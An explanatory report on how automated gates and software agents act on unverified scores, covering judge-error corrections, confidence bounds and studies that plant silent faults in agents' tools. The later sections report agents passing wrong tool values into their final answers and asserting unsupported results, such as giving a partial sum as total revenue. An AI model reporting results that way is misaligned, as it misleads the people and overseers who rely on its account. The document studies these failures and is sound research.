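# How software agents act on unverified metrics, and how the resulting decisions fail

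## What an unverified metric is and how software comes to act on it

Programs make many decisions by comparing a number with a limit. A data pipeline keeps a document for training a language model if a classifier rates it highly enough. A release system ships new code when the tests pass, and a cloud service starts more servers when processor use climbs. Nobody approves these decisions individually, because they were automated to save people that work. But the decisions can be no better than the numbers they are based on, and in some of these systems nobody has checked the numbers.

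A metric is a defined way of turning an observation into a number, such as the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. A score is the number that a metric gives for one item, model or run, such as 81.2% for last night's model. A threshold is the value that a rule compares the score with, and a gate is the rule itself, which lets an item or a release pass when its score is on the right side of the threshold. Ground truth is the correct answer, established independently of the metric. A metric is unverified when someone uses it in a decision although nobody has checked its error rate, whether it is still valid, or whether the particular score is correct. An unverified metric may still be accurate, but whoever relies on it has no way of knowing.

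A simple threshold gives only a yes or a no, but a gate can also have a third outcome for evidence too weak to act on. *AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a way of testing AI systems whose behaviour varies from run to run, defines a deployment gate based on the verdicts of a set of test scenarios and a measure of how much those tests covered. The gate deploys if the whole suite passes and coverage reaches a set minimum, blocks if the suite fails, and refers the decision to a person if the result is inconclusive or coverage falls short.

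### From measurement to record

For example, a job might run every night, score the newest version of a model and deploy it if the score exceeds 80%. The job first measures the model with an evaluation harness, which is software that runs tests on a system and computes its scores. The harness runs the model on 1,000 questions, compares each reply with an answer key and counts 812 correct replies, for a score of 81.2%. The rule compares 81.2 with 80 and returns "yes". The job acts on that result by running a script that copies the model onto the servers that customers use. It then adds a line to a log with the date, the model's version, the score and the word "deployed".

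Each step discards information. While the 1,000 replies are still available, a person could read fifty of them and discover that the model had answered in the wrong language or that the answer key had mistakes. The harness reduces the replies to a single score, and the rule reduces that score to a yes or no. Later steps can't recover what the score left out. The log line proves only that the job followed its rule, but people tend to read more into it. A colleague who opens the log a month later may take it as proof that the model was good, and tomorrow's job may use 81.2 as its baseline.

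The right ground truth depends on the claim being checked. For a single question, an answer key is enough, provided that someone competent wrote it without consulting the model. The decision to deploy rests on a larger claim, that the model will serve customers adequately. A score on 1,000 questions is only a proxy for that, and so is the threshold of 80, which somebody chose, perhaps for good reasons.

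### Four ways in which the number can be unverified

A metric may be unverified because nobody has measured how often it is wrong. For a gate, that means measuring the share of good models it passes (sensitivity) and the share of bad ones it stops (specificity), and the team running the nightly job may know neither. One example is Code Review, Anthropic's tool for finding bugs in proposed code changes. When it launched in March 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic rolls out Code Review for Claude Code*, the company had not yet conducted or published a controlled comparison of the tool's findings with those of expert human reviewers. The tool may have been excellent, but outsiders had no error rate to judge it by. VentureBeat added that developers in a hurry may ignore a mistaken finding rather than mark it as mistaken, in which case false alarms go uncounted.

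An error rate can also go out of date. Suppose the team did compare its 1,000 questions with customers' experience two years ago, when most customers wrote in English about their bills. If half of them now write in Spanish about something else, the old comparison no longer supports the 80% rule, even though the harness computes the score as before. GitHub, a service where many teams store and review code, guards against a narrow version of this problem. According to its *Troubleshooting required status checks*, a check that passed on an earlier version of a change doesn't count for the latest version. GitHub's *Status checks* adds that the service archives check results after 400 days, and that a team must rerun any archived required check before merging. Neither rule can detect that a test no longer matches what users need.

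A sound metric can also give a bad reading. One night the harness times out on 400 of the 1,000 questions, finds 492 correct replies among the 600 that came back, and reports 82%, and the model is released. Had the harness counted the missing replies as wrong, the score would have been 49.2%. The 82% is a fair estimate if the timeouts struck at random, but not if they struck mainly on the hard questions, and the reported score is the same either way. This is a silent fault, a failure that returns a well-formed but wrong or incomplete value, whereas a loud fault would have produced an explicit error message. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a very similar fault on a healthcare platform that coding agents built for an operator with no formal software training. One report there computed its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a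 result, so checks that returned nothing were left out of the total.

In the remaining case, nothing is measured, and the software uses a default or leftover value instead. For example, an evaluation harness fails to start, and the nightly job reads a variable that still holds yesterday's 81.2 and passes the new model on the old model's score. GitHub's documentation describes different defaults for skipped jobs and skipped workflows. If a condition in the configuration causes a job to be skipped, GitHub reports its status as "Success", and the change can merge even if the job was a required check. A failed job can have a similar effect, because GitHub skips the jobs that depend on it and those jobs report no failure. But if a filter skips an entire workflow, which is a set of jobs, the associated checks stay "Pending" and the merge is blocked.

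Other designers have chosen differently from those defaults. CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests for software teams, had planned to report skipped jobs to GitHub as successes. CircleCI's *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* announces that it will not report them at all, so every required check must run and pass. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, has an autoscaler that adds or removes copies of a program by comparing their average load with a target. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the autoscaler counts a copy with a missing reading as running at 100% of the target when it is about to remove copies, and at 0% when it is about to add them. Suppose the target is 60% processor use, three copies report 30% and a fourth reports nothing. The three readings alone average half the target. Counting the fourth copy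 at 60% raises the average to 37.5%, or 0.625 of the target, which weakens the case for removing copies. The assumed value is probably wrong, but it makes the autoscaler less likely to change the number of copies.

### "The code ran" and "the number is right"

On each of the nights just described, the log of the nightly job could end with "job completed". That message means only that the program started, executed its instructions and exited without an error. The number is right if it agrees with the ground truth closely enough for the decision that depends on it. The computer produces evidence that the code ran as a by-product, with almost no extra effort, but evidence that the number is right has to come from somewhere other than the program.

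On the platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied, several monitors watched over the backups. They ran and correctly reported that certain intermediate events had occurred, but none of this established that a usable backup existed. An audit on the same platform stopped running altogether without reporting a failure, so even the claim that its code ran was false. The operator could try out a web page to see whether it worked, but she couldn't see a backup and had to rely on what other software reported about it. The study covers one platform and one operator, who helped design the arrangements under study. The researchers checked her account against project records where they could, but the case can't show how common such faults are. It does show that they occur in a working system whose operator was actively looking for them.

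Adding automatic checks closes less of the gap than one might expect. *Data Quality Assessments* (Foorthuis, 2026) classifies fifteen ways of assessing data, partly by whether they take any input from the outside world. Seven use strict formal rules of the kind a program can apply by itself, and only one of those seven, comparing the data with reality, takes such input. The other six test data against specifications or other data. A rule that a score must be a number between 0 and 100 will reject a word but accept the 82% from the night of the timeouts. Foorthuis, a data specialist at the brewer Heineken, calls this style of checking somewhat tautological, since it can find only departures from what the rule's author wrote down beforehand. The classification is his own analysis and he ran no experiment to test it, but the logic is hard to fault, because a check that doesn't use the ground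 truth can't confirm that the data agree with it.

### A person, a script and an agent

Who or what reads a metric affects whether an error in it goes any further. Until recently, the reader was either a person looking at a dashboard or a fixed script. Now it can also be a software agent, a program that chooses and carries out actions without approval of each one. The agents in this report are usually built on a language model. Ferris and Bonilla describe coding agents as a loop in which the model proposes an action, a surrounding program executes it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action, until the task ends.

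| Decision-maker | Information available | Possible grounds for questioning the score | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at a dashboard | The score, its recent history, and whatever the person knows from elsewhere, such as this morning's network outage | Anything, including a hunch that no rule anticipated | Hold the release, read the raw replies, ask a colleague, or click "approve" without looking |
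| Fixed script | The inputs that its author listed | Conditions that its author wrote in advance | The programmed responses, identical every time |
| Language-model agent | Whatever text and files its tools return | Anything implausible in that material, though not reliably the same thing on every run | Rerun the test, open the logs, edit code or deploy, as far as its permissions reach |

Given the 82% from the night of the timeouts, the script would deploy unless its author had required 1,000 replies. A person might remember that the network was down, or might be busy and see only a green number. An agent with access to the log could find the 400 timeouts and rerun the test, which no script would do unprompted, or it could proceed as the script does. Foorthuis groups language models with the exploratory methods, which can flag suspicious data without settling whether the data are wrong.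 He notes that their output isn't fully predictable and depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. He also lists them as taking no input from external reality, unlike interviews and field observation, which people carry out. An agent can therefore have good grounds for suspecting a number but be unable to check it, unless someone has given it a tool to get information from outside the data.

Agents can take a wider range of actions than scripts, and unlike advisory software, they take those actions themselves. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* ties the risk to the stakes of an action, whether anyone can reverse it, and the agent's tools and memory. By these criteria, the same faulty score is far worse if it triggers the deletion of records than if it triggers a deployment that the team can undo in a minute.

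### Decision authority in software delivery

In *From Assistance to Agency*, Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026) distinguish two kinds of authority that agents can be given over CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous deployment) pipelines, which automatically build, test and release code. Data-plane authority lets an agent intervene in one run of the pipeline, such as by writing a patch or rerunning a test. Control-plane authority lets it change the pipeline's configuration, deployment policies and approval gates. In the nightly job, repeating the evaluation after a timeout is a data-plane action, and lowering the threshold from 80 to 75 is a control-plane change. None of the systems they examined let an agent make control-plane changes without human approval. Their evidence is a selection of research prototypes and vendors' public documents, which they acknowledge may be incomplete or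 coloured by marketing. They also worry about creep, in which small extensions of an agent's authority each look reasonable but together move control over releases away from people.

Anthropic's products moved considerably in that direction during 2026. In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said the reviewing tool would not approve changes, because "that's still a human call". Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reported that in August the company began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, starting with new sessions on three subscription plans. In that mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced a set of agents that review proposed changes,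 repair them and, where a team's policy permits, approve them.

People still write that policy, so they nominally control what gets approved. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) notes that the company advises most customers to begin in an observe-only mode. But the policy can itself rely on unverified metrics. Anthropic's technical documentation, *Claude Approvals*, explains that a rule may depend on a model's judgement of how risky a change is, and that judgement has an error rate like any other score. Rules can't read test results, so teams must require the tests separately. The documentation also warns that a rule allowing Claude to approve doesn't by itself start a review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed. If the policy requires no human approver, a change written by a bot can then merge without anyone having looked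 at it. Because GitHub can count a skipped job as passed, a badly written configuration could even let through a change that has an approval and a passed test although no person, model or test had examined it.

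## How an unknown error rate changes a yes-or-no decision

A rule such as "deploy if the score exceeds 80%" treats the score as the truth. If the score comes from an imperfect test, accounting for the test's errors can reverse the decision. That calculation requires the test's sensitivity (the share of positive cases it reports correctly), its specificity (the share of negative cases it reports correctly), and the base rate (how common positive cases are before testing).

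### A filter that is 95% accurate and mostly wrong

Suppose a team has 1,000,000 documents for training a language model, and 1% of them are bad. The team runs a quality filter, a classifier that keeps or discards each document according to a score. The filter flags 95% of bad documents (its sensitivity) and keeps 95% of good ones (its specificity). It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 bad documents, but it also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 good ones.

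| | Bad documents | Good documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 9,500 | 49,500 | 59,000 |
| Kept | 500 | 940,500 | 941,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 59,000 deletions, about 16%, are correct. The filter has the same 5% error rate on good and bad documents, but there are 99 times as many good ones. Filtering reduces the share of bad documents from 1% to about 0.05%, but it deletes roughly five good documents for each bad one. Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. It is about 95% for this filter and would be about 99% for a filter that deleted nothing.

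The same filter would do much better on other data. If 20% of the documents were bad, 83% of its deletions would be right. If the team had tested it on a sample that was half bad, 95% of its deletions would have been right, and the team might have expected the same from the full collection. Better sensitivity would hardly help. Catching every bad document would raise the share of correct deletions on the full collection from 16% to 17%, whereas a specificity of 99.9% would raise it to 91%.

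### Correcting a judge's pass rate

A release gate usually acts on a proportion and not on single items. Say that an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of another system, passes 80% of a model's answers, and that the gate requires 75%. "Positive" now means that the judge passes the answer, and the true cases are the correct answers. The 80% consists of correct answers that the judge recognised and wrong answers that slipped through:

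observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests in epidemiology, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Suppose the measured rate is 80% and the judge's sensitivity is 0.95. If the judge's specificity is 0.90, the true rate is 0.70/0.85, or about 82%. With a specificity of 0.70 it is about 77%, and with 0.50 it is about 67%. The true rate is above the 75% gate in the first two cases but below it in the last. A team that has never measured the judge's specificity can't tell which case it is in.

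The raw score can be too high or too low. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 overrates models whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above it. It also multiplies the true difference between any two models by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.6 here, so a difference of 10 percentage points shows up as 6.

### The uncertainty in the corrected figure

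In practice the team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have graded. That sample is usually small, and its uncertainty carries over into the corrected rate. The basic variance formula that Lee and colleagues use is

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate, t is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are the estimated sensitivity and specificity. The judge has graded n answers, and the calibration set has m₀ wrong answers and m₁ correct ones. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers, the calibration set has 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones, and Se is 0.95 and Sp is 0.70. The corrected rate is 77%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 84%. The 75% threshold lies inside that interval, so we can't tell from these data whether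 the model meets it. Having the judge grade a million more answers would narrow the interval only to about 71% to 83%, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating Se and Sp from 200 human labels.

Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true accuracies, with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. Their corrected intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few accuracies. The corrected intervals were also reliable on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. On that benchmark, using the same number of human labels to estimate a model's win rate directly would have given a more precise answer than correcting the scores of any of the seven judges they examined. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval,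 one judge was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise.

### When the correction misleads

The correction is valid only if the judge's error rates on the new answers match those on the calibration set. The share of correct answers can differ between the two sets, which is an advantage over several competing methods. But among correct answers, and among incorrect ones, the judge's verdict must not depend on which model wrote the answer or on its length or style. Teams want this to be true because they could then calibrate a judge once and reuse the result for every new model.

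In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested a shared calibration on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the shared calibration put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind. The correction increased the error, and nothing in the interval indicated that the ranking was wrong.

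The reason is the denominator, the judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Random guessing would score 0. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch between the calibration and the model. Calibrating separately for each model removed the confident error, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge's scores only to refine them, put the right model ahead but overstated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's quality separately for each model and weakening the claim where that quality is low or uneven. However, favourable diagnostics don't guarantee a correct result. On maths questions they looked favourable and the two models were practically tied, yet the shared correction still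 produced a clear "winner".

Agents make the assumption harder to defend, because the judge has to read a long record of actions and not a single answer. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis of web agents, which they did not rerun. In it, three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Length may not be the cause, but an agent that takes a longer route to the same result would look worse than it is. Ameur and colleagues also derive the size of the resulting error. For a model whose true rate is t, the corrected score is off by

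[t × (Se for this model − Se in calibration) + (1 − t) × (Sp in calibration − Sp for this model)] / (Se + Sp − 1 in calibration)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, but its sensitivity drops to 0.85 on a new agent whose true success rate is 77%, a correction that still assumes 0.95 gives a score of about 65%, and the agent fails a gate it should have passed. The preferred remedy is to have people grade a random sample of each agent's runs.

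Occasionally the mismatch is obvious because the corrected rate is impossible. If the judge passes a larger share of answers than its supposed sensitivity, the formula gives a rate above 100%, as happened to 30 of 35 corrected scores in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026). If the judge passes a smaller share than its supposed false-positive rate, the result is negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one estimate of specificity was based on three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, replaces negative results with zero and states the rule. A gate that did the same without disclosing it would hide the mismatch.

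### What a run without failures proves

Some gates require a clean run: no failures in n trials. If the true failure rate is r and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives an upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 12 trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 22%, because any higher rate would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) uses both figures to plan how banks might test AI agents that help check credit models. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives 2,995 trials for a bound of 0.1%. For n trials, the bound is close to 3/n once n reaches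 a few dozen.

A result of "no failures observed" can mean very little. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that try to draw harmful replies from a model. A model that gives a harmful reply to one such prompt in 1,000 would still have a 59% chance of a perfect result. Kaur doesn't conclude that such tests are worthless. A perfect result is about 14 times as likely if the model fails 0.5% of the time as it is if the model fails 1% of the time, which makes it good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, which is hardly evidence at all.

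The bound applies only to the kind of input the team tested. If customers send something different, the clean run puts no limit on how often the model fails for them. The bound also holds only if the grader catches every failure. If it catches only 70% of them, 299 clean results bound the failure rate at about 1.4% instead of 1%. If nobody knows what share the grader catches, the clean results give no bound.

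### Why related test cases count for fewer

Independence is the other condition, and test sets often violate it. A team may write ten versions of one question by changing the names and numbers. A model that can't do the underlying problem will probably fail most of them, so the ten results tell the team little more than one would. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective number of independent cases. Kaur calculates that a test set with 25 prompts per group and a correlation of only 0.1 carries about 29% of the information that the same number of independent prompts would.

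*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of drawing problems from fewer templates on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school maths problem from a template. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when they all came from ten templates. With ten templates, the usual 95% confidence interval was no wider and contained the true score only about half the time. The correlation within templates was roughly 0.74, so by the textbook formula the 100 problems from ten templates were worth about 13 independent ones.

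Some groupings matter less. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found that tasks from the same project were only weakly related, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. The effect is much larger in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Allowing for the grouping cuts its effective size to about 130 questions and widens the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Three leading models finished within one point of each other, so the benchmark can't show which is best.

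The effective sample size can also depend on what the team wants to estimate. In one experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. A single effective sample size on a dashboard could therefore mislead anyone who used it for a threshold other than the one it was calculated for.

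Repeated grading has the same weakness. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times, and on one benchmark the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones. Ameur and colleagues point out that if a judge is wrong more than half the time about some type of run, taking the majority of several calls makes it wrong even more often.

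When a test run shows no errors, it is safe to count groups of related cases instead of individual cases. Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes a pilot with 12 families of test cases and two variants of each, for 24 outputs. If none had errors, treating them as 24 independent trials would give an upper bound of about 12% on the error rate. He counts the 12 families instead, which gives a bound of 22%.

### Choosing a threshold

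A gate can account for this uncertainty by moving its threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this in two steps, which can be applied to the 75% gate and the judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The first step adjusts for the judge's errors. This judge would pass 78.75% of the answers from a model that is right exactly 75% of the time (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.30), so the threshold moves from 75% to 78.75%. The second step adds a margin for chance, both in the test and in the estimates of the judge's error rates. With 1,000 graded answers, a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and a 5% risk of passing a model that is right only 75% of the time, the threshold rises to about 83%, so the model that scored 80% no longer passes.

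This protects against releasing a bad model but also rejects some good ones. A model with a true accuracy of 77% should pass but would usually fail. More human labels or a better judge would reduce the margin. The method relies on an approximation that Feng and colleagues say may break down when the calibration set is very small or failures are rare. If the team picked this model because it scored highest among many, its score also tends to be too high, and the margin does not account for that.

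A gate for rare failures can likewise use the upper bound on the failure rate instead of the count. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, reported no false alarms among 20 components, which left an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. The result passed because the protocol had set a tolerance of 20% in advance. It would not have passed with a tolerance of 10%. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) also computes a lower bound and, like the gate in *AgentAssay*, has a third outcome for evidence too weak to count as success or failure. A yes-or-no rule based only on the score will often put such cases under "yes".

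How much risk to accept depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which statistics alone can't determine. Deleting a document flagged by the filter makes sense if the chance that it is bad, times the harm of keeping a bad document, exceeds the chance that it is good, times the harm of losing a good one. With 16% of the flags correct, deletion makes sense only if keeping a bad document is at least 5.2 times as harmful as losing a good one. That may well be true of leaked medical records but probably isn't true of dull product descriptions, even if the filter is equally accurate for both.

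Kaur applies the same reasoning to releases. If an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, release makes sense only once the odds that the model is unsafe fall to 1 to 100. Suppose the odds start out even, an unsafe model fails 1% of the time, and a safe one fails half as often. Reaching those odds then takes 915 independent trials without a failure. If both failure rates are ten times lower, it takes 9,204 trials. If they are a hundred times lower, it takes 92,097, far more than the 2,100 prompts in the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed.

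Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes a rule for deciding whether an agent is worth using, based on its cost and the uncertainty in how much time it saves. In one example, the agent costs $100,000 to set up and $100 for each of 20 jobs, and an hour of staff time costs $150. To pay for itself, the agent must save more than 34 hours per job, after subtracting the time people spend checking its work. Under the rule, the agent is worth using only if the lower end of the 95% interval for that saving is above 34 hours. An average saving of 40 hours, with an interval from 25 to 55, would not be enough.

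## What software agents do when a value is wrong but looks normal

Error rates and thresholds concern how a metric behaves over many uses, but a software agent deals with one value at a time. That value usually comes from a tool, which is any program the agent can call, such as a search engine, a database or an evaluation harness. If the value is wrong, the damage depends on whether the agent questions it before using it.

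A wrong value can look normal. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent four requests to a commercial data service that filters records by job level and company size. A request for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees, written in the vendor's format, returned 28,417 results. Writing "vice_president" instead of "vp" returned 0. Writing the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma returned 160,884, the same number as leaving out company size. Every response carried the status code for success and no error message, so an agent that used the hyphen would get no warning and would report nearly six times the right number.

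Wrong values that look normal are silent faults, unlike rejected requests, which are loud. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, defines a silent failure as a call that appears to succeed but returns information that isn't good enough for the task, with nothing that adequately discloses the limitation. By that definition, even an accurate figure can be a silent failure if it is ambiguous, for instance because it lacks a unit.

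### Planting a fault and watching the agent

Researchers can't use ordinary logs to measure how often agents miss silent faults, because the logs record the wrong values as normal ones. Instead, they plant the faults themselves, using a program between the agent and its tools that passes most results through unchanged and alters chosen ones. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this test in *Tools Fail*. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three other models the output of a broken calculator, and the models tended to copy the wrong result. Those models are long out of date, but newer experiments apply the same idea to agents doing longer tasks.

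In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, such as a file system, a trading interface and a travel booking service. The models formed three pairs, one each from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek (R1 and V3) and Qwen3 families. Each pair had a reasoning model, which writes out its deliberation before it answers, and an ordinary "instruct" model.

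Each run contained at most one planted fault. Three kinds were loud: a timeout, a missing tool, and a renamed parameter that made the call fail. In the silent kind, the tool returned a value of the usual type and shape but with the wrong content, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item. A separate language model, which wasn't told whether a run contained a fault, labeled whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, based on the result and the agent's next words. Its labels matched Kraishan's on 86% of the 92 runs that Kraishan also coded by hand.

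Excluding runs in which the planned fault never occurred left 1,694 of 1,920 runs. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of runs with a silently altered value. They also did so in 26.8% of runs in which the call had worked correctly. The 58.8% figure is fairly uncertain (95% confidence interval 46% to 71%), but even the top of that range is far below 91.3%.

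Because agents also raised false alarms, the 58.8% overstates how often the altered value itself prompted an objection. If agents object to 26.8% of results regardless of content, the altered value prompted an objection in only about 44% of the runs that would otherwise have had none. The agents detected silently wrong values with a sensitivity of 58.8% and a specificity of 73.2%, so if 5% of tool results were silently wrong, only about one objection in ten would concern a wrong result. An operator who investigated several objections might soon stop reading them.

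Larger models show the same gap between explicit and silent faults. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 400 tasks, with faults that were either explicit or silent, and either temporary or permanent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when every tool worked, 49% when a tool returned a temporary error message, and 6% when a tool returned a temporary wrong value. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71%, 60% and 7% under the same three conditions. Calling the tool again would have cleared either kind of temporary fault, but the agents mostly didn't repair the silent ones. These figures come from a standard prompt that didn't warn about unreliable tools.

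### How often the wrong value reaches the answer

An agent might object to a value and use it anyway, or drop it without comment, so researchers also need to check its final answer. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the output of three tools and counted how often the wrong content appeared in the final answers of 14 models: four versions of Qwen3, Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, two Gemma 4 models, GPT-5.4 mini and nano, two GPT-OSS models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Muse Glimmer. They also asked each model the same questions without any tool, to count how often it adopted wrong content on questions it could answer correctly on its own.

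| Tool | Plausible change to its output | Wrong content adopted, all items | Wrong content adopted, items the model gets right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A wrong but believable answer, such as a former chancellor in place of the present one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent that summarises documents | One main claim replaced by a false one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor doing arithmetic | Every number multiplied or divided by a factor between 1.01 and 2, with half of the signs reversed | 35.5% | 33.5% |

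The search figures come from a demanding test in which Yang and colleagues removed the correct answer from the results, leaving only the model's memory to contradict the false one. A model should favor a recent search over its memory when facts change, but that doesn't justify most of the cases. On questions whose answers never change and which the models could answer without searching, they adopted the wrong content in 53.9% of runs. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" when given altered results.

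Adopting a faulty tool's output is harder to defend in arithmetic, because the models could do most of these calculations themselves. The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the problems without a tool, but when given a faulty one, they reported its number on about half or more of the problems they could solve. Muse Glimmer adopted the faulty output in only 5% of arithmetic runs and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 8%, but in web search their rates were 68% and 41%. A model's resistance to one faulty tool is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another.

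A smaller test covered four more capable models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, on 90 of the search questions. When they received the wrong answer, they adopted it 49% to 59% of the time overall, and 33% to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. Each model ran only once per question in each condition, and the confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 5's rate on those previously correct questions runs from 14% to 55%. The test is too small to rank the models, but it shows that the problem isn't limited to cheap ones. It didn't cover arithmetic or document summaries.

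Errors from several tools can combine. In one set of 54 tasks, an agent had to look up a fact, find the matching number in a table, and do a calculation. With correct tools, six models averaged more than 98% accuracy. When both the lookup and the calculation returned wrong values, accuracy dropped to between 20% and 26%.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, used a more realistic environment, with real files, databases and a local web server. They set 30 tasks whose answers a program could check, and each task offered another way to reach the answer if the usual tool failed. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 under nine types of fault, for a total of 2,100 runs. They graded each final answer as correct, as an honest failure (the agent said it couldn't get the data or gave no result) or as a fabrication (the agent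 asserted a wrong or unsupported result).

DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of runs, Llama 70B in 18.7%, Claude Haiku in 19.0% and Llama 8B in 25.9%. For every model, truncated data led to fabrication most often, at a rate of 38.3% overall and 27.2% for DeepSeek. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue. The true total was $48,750. "Fabrication" is a slightly misleading word for this, since the agent correctly added incomplete data.

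The 38.3% probably understates the danger. Kaynar and colleagues counted all 307 runs in which the truncation fault fired, including 84 where it changed nothing because the tool's output had no rows or numbers to remove or distort. They also conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. That is true of their data, but fault type accounted for only about 6% of the variance in fabrication and the model for about 4%, so neither helps much in predicting whether a particular run will go wrong.

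### Error messages get more attention than content

Kraishan attributes the gap to agents responding to error messages and paying less attention to what a tool returns. Agents detected the three loud faults at almost the same rate, between 91.2% and 91.6%, even though the faults called for different responses (retrying, finding another tool and rewriting the request). The detection rate for silent corruption was 33 percentage points lower, although the corruption usually occurred at the same point in a run as a timeout. An agent can recognise an error message by reading it, but it needs some idea of the right value to recognise a wrong one, for example from knowing the capacity of a fuel tank or the length that a list had a moment ago.

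Yang and colleagues found that agents were less likely to adopt a wrong value when it was obviously wrong. In web search, agents adopted plausible wrong answers 68.0% of the time but unrelated ones, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, only 12.6% of the time. In arithmetic, they adopted 56.3% of wrong results with the correct sign and 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. So agents do check content to some extent, but the check seems to catch gross errors and let moderate ones through. It would probably miss a pass rate reported as 82% instead of 49%, because the wrong figure still has the right sign, range and format.

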